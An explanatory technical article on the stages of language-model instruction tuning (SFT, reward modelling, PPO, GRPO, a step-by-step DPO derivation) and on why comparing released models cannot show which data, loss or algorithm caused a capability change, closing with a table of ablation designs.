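# What causes capability changes in instruction tuning: data mixture, loss function and preference optimisation

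## The stages of instruction tuning and what can be varied in each

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model to be an assistant. In pretraining, a neural network processes a very large body of text and adjusts its weights to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues text without treating it as a request. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training after pretraining, gives the example of a quiz question, which a base model is likely to follow with another quiz question because quizzes in the training data usually continue that way.

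Developers tune the base model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example responses. Preference training uses comparisons between better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning then lets the model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. This order is common but not universal. The fully open Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) follow it, while *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts six stages of reinforcement learning between SFT and a final round of preference training.

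Each stage has its own data, loss function (the quantity that training reduces) and numerical settings. Developers often change several of these between one model and the next. If the new model is better at mathematics and worse at recalling facts, any of the changes, or a combination of them, could be responsible.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT uses prompts paired with responses, and it trains the model to reproduce those responses. People wrote many of the early datasets; today other models write most of the text. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

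$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next response token, given the prompt and the response so far. This is the pretraining loss with one difference: the sum usually runs over response tokens only. The prompt serves as context and contributes nothing to the loss. In Rufus-Air's SFT data, which include long records of tool use, Chang and colleagues count 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion enter the loss. The rest are system messages, user turns and tool output.

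The data mixture is the set of datasets and the proportion of each, and those proportions depend on whether they are measured in examples or tokens. General tool-use examples make up 39.6% of Rufus-Air's SFT examples but only 14.2% of the tokens in the loss. Mathematics makes up 12.7% of the examples but 29.4% of the tokens, because its responses contain long chains of reasoning. Example counts alone therefore give a poor idea of what the model mostly trained on.

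Training code processes examples in small groups, and the formula above doesn't specify whether to sum or average the token losses within each group. Runs that differ in this choice can both be accurately described as "standard SFT". Summing gives every token the same weight, while averaging gives more weight to tokens grouped with short responses. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that its SFT run averaged the loss, the default in the version of the code it used, whereas the logged run of the original OLMo 2 1B model summed it.

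The SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons before answering contain about 2.27 million examples, a third of them from a single mathematics source. Two larger open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated many of the responses. Ettinger and colleagues trained for two epochs at several learning rates, then merged the weights of two checkpoints from runs with different rates to produce the SFT model.

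### Reward models and the RLHF objective

SFT gives the model responses to imitate, and preference training adds examples of what to avoid. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The label can come from a person, an AI judge or an assumption about which model writes better responses. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs by taking the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, without judging any pair individually.

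Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs in two steps, and keeps its name when the feedback comes from an AI. The first step trains a reward model, a network $r_\phi(x, y)$ that gives any response a score. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, which ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

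Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers either response; a lead of one point means 73%, and two points 88%. Training the reward model means making the observed preferences as probable as possible, so its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)\big].$$

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave it unchanged. The derivation of DPO uses this property.

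In the second step the language model trains to raise its score while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the trained model writes. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises this divergence. Without such a penalty, the model may drift toward odd responses that the reward model overrates, because the learned score imperfectly approximates the raters' judgement.

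### PPO, GRPO and automatically checked answers

The first term of the RLHF objective is an average over responses from the model under training, so the training loop has to generate them. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for this, the current model generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts from a partial response how much reward is still to come. The reward model's scores train this network too (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). The advantage is the reward received minus the reward the value function predicted. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the benefit of moving a token's probability very far in one update. The updated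 model then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats.

This is online training, since the model learns from responses it generates during training. It also takes a lot of compute and is hard to tune. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, mention the repeated sampling, the extra network, and the sensitivity to $\beta$, the clipping range and the learning rate. The result of a comparison between PPO and another algorithm therefore depends partly on how well the experimenters tuned these settings.

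Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. *WildTrace* (2026) describes it as sampling a group of responses to each prompt and computing each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the rewards of the others in the group.

GRPO is popular in the stage where a program checks the answers, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this stage as one in which a fixed rule replaces the learned reward model and returns a binary reward. In Olmo 3, one program compares mathematical answers with reference answers, another runs test cases on generated code, and a set of functions checks whether responses obey constraints in the prompt. The distinction from RLHF is not always clear, though. About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in this stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model are general chat, and a language model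 scores the responses to these between 0 and 1.

The data for this stage are prompts with a way of checking answers, rather than finished responses. The prompts' difficulty relative to the current model is crucial, because if all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. Ettinger and colleagues therefore had the starting 7B model attempt each prompt eight times and dropped the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. Chang and colleagues, in their reasoning stage, drew 16 responses per prompt and kept only groups with an average reward above zero and no higher than 0.8. Such filters can complicate attribution, because two runs that begin with the same RL data but different starting models may train on different prompts.

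Training methods that share an algorithm name can also differ. Ettinger and colleagues list seven changes to plain GRPO, including normalising the loss over all tokens in a batch instead of per response and dropping the KL term. Chang and colleagues also set the KL term to zero in their reasoning stage. Without this term, the reference model does not influence training.

### Deriving DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without using a separate reward model or generating responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), starting from the same RLHF objective. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the full algebra, which can be summarised in four steps.

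**Step 1: solve the RLHF objective.** The algebra is easier to follow with a short name for the log-ratio, which compares a response's probability under a model $\pi$ with its probability under the reference model:

$$\ell_\pi(x, y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the model's own responses, so for a single prompt it merges with the reward:

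$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y) - \beta\, \ell_\pi(x, y)\big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\ell_\pi(x, y) - r(x, y)/\beta\big].$$

Subtracting $r/\beta$ outside a logarithm is the same as dividing by $e^{r/\beta}$ inside it. The bracket is therefore the logarithm of a fraction, with $\pi(y \mid x)$ as the numerator and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$ as the denominator. Its average would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values do not add up to 1 over all responses. Call their sum the partition function, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

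$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference model with each response reweighted according to its reward, more sharply when $\beta$ is small.

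**Step 2: express the reward through the model.** The formula for $\pi^*$ is of no direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta\, \ell_{\pi^*}(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

**Step 3: cancel the partition function.** Insert this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and drops out of the difference:

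$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell_{\pi^*}(x, y_c) - \beta\, \ell_{\pi^*}(x, y_r)\big).$$

**Step 4: fit the model to the preferences.** Put the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, write $\ell_\theta$ for its log-ratio, and minimise the negative log-probability of the observed labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell_\theta(x, y_c) - \beta\, \ell_\theta(x, y_r)\big)\Big].$$

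This is the reward model's loss with $\beta\, \ell_\theta$ as the score. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from each model. The gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and it gives more weight to pairs whose implied scores are further from the correct ranking. DPO is usually offline, meaning the pairs come from a fixed set collected beforehand.

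### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

The derivation proves that the two methods aim at the same model, but only under conditions that real training runs meet at best roughly:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward.
- Both methods use the same reference model and the same $\beta > 0$, and the reference model gives every possible response some probability.
- The network can represent the optimal distribution $\pi^*$.
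- The preference data are plentiful and cover the possible responses well enough to determine the reward, up to a constant for each prompt.
- Training reaches the optimum: of the DPO loss on one side, and of both the reward model's loss and the RLHF objective on the other.

The third condition matters in practice. A language model has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and response, so it generally can't represent every distribution. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then only approximates the true reward, and that the approximation depends on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data. They construct a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a model with one adjustable parameter that can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses,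 DPO raises the probability of the first. The second response, which is the best, becomes less likely, and the average reward falls below the reference model's. This happens even though every comparison follows the true reward and the data are unlimited. A toy model proves only that this failure is possible, but it shows that changing the proportions of a preference dataset can alter a DPO model even when raters' preferences stay the same.

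The fourth and fifth conditions interact. When each pair carries a single label, the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling however wide the gap between the two responses becomes. In an actual run, the learning rate and the number of steps also affect how far DPO moves the model from the reference model. Lambert describes this distance as fixed by $\beta$ and the dataset, which is true of the theoretical optimum.

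Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for another condition: the RLHF optimum must give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Their equations support a narrower conclusion, that this condition tests the reference model, and therefore the SFT stage before it, more than it distinguishes the two algorithms. At the ideal optimum of either method, the log-probability gap between the two responses equals the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. Say the reward difference is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so that training shifts the gap by 7. If the reference model favoured the rejected response by 10, the optimum still favours it by 3, which is a bad outcome under both DPO and RLHF.

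### A worked example

At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so both log-ratios for a preference pair are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the margin is $2 - (-5) = 7$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 7) = 0.403$.

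If the chosen response instead falls by 2 and the rejected one by 9, the margin is again $-2 - (-9) = 7$.

| | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen response rises | +2 | −5 | 7 | 0.403 |
| Both responses fall | −2 | −9 | 7 | 0.403 |

In the first outcome, the chosen response has become about 7.4 times as likely as before. In the second, it has become about 7.4 times less likely, and the lost probability has gone to responses that appear nowhere in the pair. The loss is the same in both cases. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a practical example from a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widens although the chosen response's log-probability can drift down. Several DPO variants still use preferences directly but change the loss to try to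 prevent this. Anyone explaining a capability change after DPO should record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, because the loss curve cannot distinguish these outcomes.

The example also shows that a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing how the loss is computed. *WildTrace* lists $\beta = 5$ for DPO on Olmo 3 7B, fifty times the default above. With the loss as derived here, $\beta = 5$ and a margin of 7 would give a loss of almost zero. But some implementations divide each log-probability by the length of the response. If both responses have 500 tokens, the margin shrinks to 0.014 and the loss is 0.659, only slightly below its starting value.

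### The ingredients, stage by stage

Learning rates differ by more than a factor of ten between stages. Chang and colleagues used a peak of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT, after trial runs at much higher values were unstable, and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding. *WildTrace* gives $8 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for both DPO and GRPO.

The number of training steps can also be varied, and the training loss is a poor guide to choosing it. In Rufus-Air's SFT run, the loss kept falling through all three epochs, but scores on held-out tests levelled off within the first. Chang and colleagues therefore carried forward checkpoint 3799 from a run of more than 7,100 steps. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B comes from extending the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think 32B from 750 steps to 2,300.

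In principle a developer can vary each ingredient in the table separately, but some change together unless the developer prevents it. Longer SFT responses change the token proportions of the mixture, and a new SFT model usually means a new reference model for the preference stage.

| Ingredient | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning with checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Source, topic, difficulty | Source and topic; overlap with the SFT prompts | Need a checkable answer; difficulty for the current model |
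| Responses | Author (person or model), length, format | Authors of the chosen and rejected responses; quality gap between them | The model's own; number per prompt and length limit |
| Proportions | Share of each dataset, by examples or by tokens | Share of pairs from each source | Share of prompts from each domain |
| Token weights | Which tokens count; sum or average | Sum or average over the response | Average per response or over the whole batch |
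| Preference labels | None | People, an AI judge, or a strong model paired with a weak one | None |
| Reward model | None | Separate network for PPO; implicit in DPO | A checking program; sometimes an AI judge |
| Source of samples | Fixed dataset | Current model for PPO; usually a fixed dataset for DPO | Current model |
| Loss | Next-token loss on responses | Reward-model loss and PPO's clipped loss; or DPO or a variant | Clipped loss of GRPO or a relative |
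| β | None | Needed for both PPO and DPO; DPO values of 0.1 and 5 both occur | Often zero |
| Reference model | None | Usually the SFT model | No role when β is zero |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ in the runs above | 10⁻⁶ for DPO in the run above | 10⁻⁶ in the runs above |
| Number of steps | Two epochs (Olmo 3), three (Rufus-Air) | One epoch of DPO (Olmo 3) | 750, later 2,300 (Olmo 3 and 3.1 Think 32B) |

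## Why comparing finished models does not reveal causes

To see what a comparison of two released models leaves out, it helps to define the effect of a single ingredient.

### The causal question

Write a model's score on a benchmark as a function of everything that went into its training:

$$Y = f(m, d, l, a, h, s).$$

Here $m$ is the base model, $d$ the data, $l$ the loss, $a$ the algorithm, $h$ the numerical settings (learning rate, β and so on) and $s$ the seed, which fixes the random choices of the run. The effect of replacing data $d$ with data $d'$ is the average change in score when the data change and nothing else does:

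$$\text{effect}(d \to d') = \mathbb{E}_s\big[f(m, d', l, a, h, s) - f(m, d, l, a, h, s)\big].$$

The average runs over seeds because two runs with identical ingredients can differ by chance. Both terms use the same seed, which Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) recommend in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* for measuring how a run's history affects its result. They also name a setting that many training reports omit, so two recipes that look identical on paper can differ in whether the optimiser's running averages of past gradients carry over between stages or restart from zero.

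The effect of a change in training depends on the base model, loss, algorithm and settings. A claim that a dataset "adds 3 points" therefore needs either a named base model or an average over a stated set of them. Keeping everything else equal can mean using the same settings on both sides, or giving each side the best settings found in an equally large search. A learning rate that suits PPO may be a poor choice for DPO, so a comparison that holds it fixed may mostly measure that mismatch. The two kinds of comparison test different things and can give different results.

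A comparison of two released models measures something else:

$$f(m_1, d_1, l_1, a_1, h_1, s_1) - f(m_2, d_2, l_2, a_2, h_2, s_2).$$

Comparing two finished models means comparing one training run with another, and the runs may differ in every input, including the data mixture, loss function and preference optimisation. Isolating the effect of the data would require the score of a model trained on the second model's data with everything else kept from the first, and usually nobody has trained that model.

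The problem predates today's language models. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) considers one agent trained with PPO on one curriculum and another trained with a different algorithm, Rainbow, on a different curriculum. Because both algorithm and curriculum differ, comparing the agents' success rates reveals little about the algorithms alone. *When Does Pre-Trained Capacity Help Causal Learning?* (2026) likewise calls its own comparison of two systems descriptive, because their data, architecture, supervision and training procedure all differ.

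### A six-point lead with two opposite explanations

Here is an invented example that is kinder than most real cases. Model A, trained on new data with DPO, scores 66. Model B, trained on old data with PPO, scores 60. They share a base model, their developers tuned both equally well, and chance variation is negligible. Switching from PPO to DPO changes both the loss and the algorithm, but count it as one change here. That leaves two differences, and the following two sets of effects both produce the observed scores exactly:

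| | Old data, PPO (model B) | New data, PPO | Old data, DPO | New data, DPO (model A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data add 8, DPO costs 2 | 60 | 68 | 58 | 66 |
| New data cost 2, DPO adds 8 | 60 | 58 | 68 | 66 |

The developer has seen only the outer two columns. If the top row is true, the best next step is to keep the new data and return to PPO. If the bottom row is true, that step produces a model that scores 58, lower than either existing model.

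The two changes might also have no effect separately but add six points together. In that case, the gain cannot be divided into a share from the data and a share from the other change. A factorial design, in which all four combinations are trained, can detect such an interaction.

Testing the two models on more benchmarks does not separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. If the effects simply add up, the lead $\Delta_j$ on benchmark $j$ is the sum of a data effect $\delta_j$ and an algorithm effect $\alpha_j$. Ten benchmarks then give ten equations with twenty unknowns. Any ten numbers for the data effects fit the leads perfectly if each algorithm effect is set to $\Delta_j - \delta_j$. Longer benchmarks would measure each lead more precisely, but they would not show how much of it is due to the data.

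If the new data are mostly mathematics and model A leads only in mathematics, that is reasonable evidence that the data caused the lead. But it relies on an assumption from outside the comparison, that data mainly affect the skills they are about, and this assumption can fail. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the prompts of IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether responses obey explicit instructions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark rose from 0.23 to 0.28, a gain that someone who saw nothing else would probably have attributed to mathematics in the training data.

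Training a third model can distinguish the two cases, which adding a third benchmark cannot do. If the developer trains the model on the new data with PPO and changes nothing else, it will score 68 in one case and 58 in the other.

### What else differs between released models

Real comparisons rarely have only two differences. The base model is the most obvious further one, and holding the tuning data fixed shows how much it matters. Jin and colleagues ran the same IFEval training, three epochs at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, on four base models:

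| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH Level 5 before | MATH Level 5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The IFEval gains range from 17 to 47 points. They are weak evidence about instruction following in general, since training and test use the same prompts, but they do show that a gain depends on both the data and the base model. Similarly, *Amuro and Char* (2024) found that fine-tuning helped a great deal on datasets the model had not learned during pretraining, but did not help on those where it was already improving. Even the name of a base model may not be specific enough. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) applied the same post-training to checkpoints of one model taken after different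 amounts of pretraining, and found that too much pretraining made the model harder to fine-tune.

Differences in tuning effort can be mistaken for effects of the data or algorithm. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) began with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for models under 10 billion parameters. Benchmark accuracy fell after fine-tuning for Qwen 2 and four other models, including Llama 3 8B, so they cut the peak rate to a tenth of that value. Without this change, the training data would have looked harmful to those models. Developers who introduce a method have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the method it is supposed to beat.

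Differences in who wrote the responses can also confound comparisons. A new SFT dataset often has both new prompts and responses from a better writer. Comparisons of algorithms can have the same problem. A fixed set of preference pairs for DPO may contain text by a stronger model, whereas PPO learns from the trained model's own responses. If DPO gives better results, the reason may be the stronger model's text rather than the algorithm.

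Training data can also resemble the benchmark, and in the crudest case they contain the test questions, which is known as contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fairly thorough check, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact matching, near-duplicate search and similarity of meaning. *LeakScale* (2026) measures the effect of exposure by experiment. For each of two models and two subject domains, it trains one adapter (a small set of added weights) with exposure to the benchmark and one without, using the same settings and seed. But training data can also contain the benchmark's type of question without containing the actual questions, and a search for overlapping text may then find nothing.

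Response length can be a confounder or part of a training method's effect. Human and AI judges often favour longer responses, while a limit on output length can cut off a long answer before it reaches its result. If one developer allowed more output tokens in testing, length is a confounder, but if DPO made the responses longer and the judge rewarded that, the extra length is part of DPO's effect on the score. Comparing only responses of equal length removes the confounder but also removes any effect that DPO has through length, so anyone reporting such a comparison should say which effect it estimates.

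Finally, the score depends on the evaluation setup, which includes the prompt, the number of worked examples in it and the method of extracting an answer. Strictly, $f$ needs another argument for this setup. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that changing the question format alone could create or remove a large gap between two groups of models.

### Giving every model the same preparation

That finding is part of a larger study of "training on the test task", the authors' term for any training that uses knowledge about the evaluation, for example by including question-answering data or choosing data by their effect on benchmark scores. Unlike contamination, this is not cheating, and the authors assume that nobody can effectively prohibit it.

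They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining. They then fitted each benchmark's accuracy $Y$ with

$$Y = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise above the chance level $r$, and $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

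Next they fine-tuned every model for three epochs on the same task data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models gained much more, and the newer models' lead disappeared. On MMLU it fell to −0.5 points, or to +0.5 when they ran a learning-rate search for only the newer models, and neither figure differs significantly from zero.

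Individual rankings also changed, by 7.7 places on average on GSM8K and by as many as 21. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three followed similar trends with compute.

Two further experiments strengthen this explanation. In the first, the authors fine-tuned older models on the task data and compared them with the same models without that fine-tuning. This produced a gap similar to the original one, which disappeared after both groups were trained on the task. In the second, they changed the question format. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the evaluator takes the completion with the highest probability under the model as its answer. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they had a large one when the questions were rewritten as multiple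 choice with lettered options. Similarly, their lead on MMLU disappeared when its questions were put in the cloze format. This suggests that the newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, rather than more knowledgeable.

Comparing finished models can easily lead to a plausible but wrong explanation. When the models were divided by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese led by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Someone with only the leaderboard could have concluded that Chinese text improves reasoning, but no significant lead remained after equal task training.

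For GSM8K, the estimate for the part of the lead that does not pass through task training is 0.0 points, but its standard error is 3.2, so the data are compatible with a real difference of about 6 points in either direction. The causal interpretation also assumes that fine-tuning after pretraining resembles task training during it, and that the added data are enough to cancel any head start. On two harder benchmarks, the lead shrank by only 19% (MMLU-Pro) and 33% (MATH Level 5) and stayed statistically significant. The fine-tuning data may have been a poor match, since most of its questions had four answer options and MMLU-Pro has ten. When MMLU-Pro was cut to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

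Equal scores after extra training also don't prove that the newer models' original lead was superficial. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach some mathematics, in which case the newer models had a real skill and the older ones learned it. The format experiments help rule out this explanation for multiple-choice tests, but there is no equivalent experiment for GSM8K.

The same pattern appeared among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The newer ones scored higher, though by a smaller margin than among the base models, and giving every model the same task training closed the gap. The paper suggests that developers of early chat models aimed for human approval more than benchmark scores. A difference in scores between an assistant from that period and a later one may therefore reflect their developers' aims.

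### Can thousands of models replace an experiment?

The best objection is that comparing thousands of models may reveal causes, even though comparing two does not. Epidemiologists draw causal conclusions from populations in which nobody assigned the treatment, provided they adjust for other differences. Public leaderboards offer a population of models, and the base model is an obvious variable to adjust for.

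A stronger base model tends to raise all scores together, which makes skills look connected even if none influences another. Jin and colleagues therefore analyse the models within each base separately and look for one causal structure that fits several bases. They use the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. The leaderboard has a field for the base model, but the entry is often itself a fine-tuned model, so they used names, parameter counts and architecture to identify the base for 3,360 models.

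For each base model, a statistical method called independent component analysis splits the variation in scores into independent sources. The algorithm then tries every way of matching these sources across base models, and keeps the match that best fits a single set of capabilities in a single causal order. The analysis rests on these assumptions:

- Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities, with the same weights for every base model.
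- Within a base model, capabilities influence one another linearly and in the same order everywhere; only the strength of the influence may vary.
- The sources of variation are non-Gaussian and at least nearly independent, and each acts directly on one capability.
- The inferred base models are correct.

With these in place, *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* finds a chain of three capabilities, in which general ability affects instruction following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics. The structure fits Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B well. The paper excludes Qwen2-7B because it fitted worse, and limits its causal conclusions to the other four. The project page describes a check with two more base models, in which the general factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following,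 but the link from instruction following to mathematics remained.

The assumption about sources is hard to accept for instruction tuning, because a typical SFT dataset contains chat, mathematics and code and probably affects several capabilities directly. The fine-tuning test also gives mixed support. In the table above, training on IFEval prompts raised MATH scores by 5 and 3 points for the two Qwen models but did not raise them for Llama-3-8B, although the recovered graph has a weaker positive link for Llama too. GPT-4 wrote the training responses and was instructed to be concise, so the Qwen gains could come from something other than better instruction following.

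If the graph is right, researchers can use it to predict whether an improvement in instruction following should carry over to mathematics, and for which base models more than others. It can also help them avoid misreading a gain, since a higher MATH score may partly reflect better adherence to the required answer format. But they can't use it to identify which ingredient caused the improvement, because the graph doesn't include data, loss or algorithm. It groups a developer's whole recipe with the unlabelled sources of variation. If models A and B from the invented example were both on the leaderboard with the same base model, either explanation could still account for the six points after adjusting for that base.

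In principle, someone could label each model with its data and algorithm and adjust for those as well. This would require accurate records of the recipes, enough models that combine each kind of data with each algorithm, and no unrecorded differences between the teams that chose DPO and those that chose PPO. The last condition is the most doubtful, because a team's skill, compute and access to a strong teacher model plausibly affect both its choice of algorithm and its model's score. Jin and colleagues leave methods such as matching, which pairs up otherwise similar models, to future work.

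Such data are better suited to estimating what score is attainable after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, estimates this from about 7,000 models. It defines the attainable score as the level that 98% of models with that compute do not exceed. At $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, this level is 0.83 on IFEval and 0.54 on MATH Level 5. The researchers tested the curve's stability by fitting it to older models and checking it on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the attainable level kept rising.

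The study also compares base models with this attainable level. They are already close to it on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and MATH Level 5. This suggests that the instruction-tuning recipe has the most room to matter on the latter two benchmarks, but it doesn't show which part of the recipe matters. The rise in mathematics is ambiguous in the same way, because better data, better reinforcement learning and more practice on similar problems would all push the curve up. Zhang and colleagues present the curve as a description of the models they observed, and note that an underrepresented type of recipe could do better.

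### Uses of benchmark comparisons

Leaderboards are still useful for some purposes. Someone choosing between models A and B for a product needs to know which works better, and if the test resembles the intended use, a six-point lead is relevant whatever its cause. A comparison can also refute a claim that something is impossible. For example, model A's score disproves the claim that no model trained with DPO can reach 65 from this base model.

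Comparing finished models is mainly useful for forming hypotheses about what caused a capability change. A developer who sees a sudden drop in factual recall between two releases can tell where to start looking. Knowing what performance is attainable with a given amount of compute also helps the developer judge whether a gain is unusual or only brings a weak training recipe up to common practice. If the gain is specific to one question format, or disappears once both models have had the same task training, there may be no broader improvement to explain.

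## Designing an ablation that isolates one ingredient

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one ingredient of a training recipe, retrain the model and measure the difference. In the invented example of models A and B, this means training the missing model, which uses the new data with PPO. When a recipe has several new ingredients, more than one ablation is possible, and their results can conflict even when every run goes perfectly.

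### Five designs and their cost

When a new recipe changes $k$ ingredients of an old one, the designs that take the least compute either add each new ingredient to the old recipe on its own or start from the complete new recipe and return one ingredient at a time to its old setting. A swap replaces one ingredient with an alternative of the same kind. A full factorial design trains every combination of old and new settings, and a fractional factorial design trains a chosen subset of them.

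| Design | Models to train | With five ingredients | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | $k+1$ | 6 | Effect of each ingredient in the old recipe |
| Leave one out | $k+1$ | 6 | Effect of each ingredient in the new recipe |
| Swap | 2 per swap | 2 for one swap | Difference between two alternatives |
| Fractional factorial | $2^{k-p}$ | 8 or 16 | Average effects, mixed with some interactions |
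| Full factorial | $2^k$ | 32 | All effects and all interactions |

Repeating each run with several seeds multiplies these numbers.

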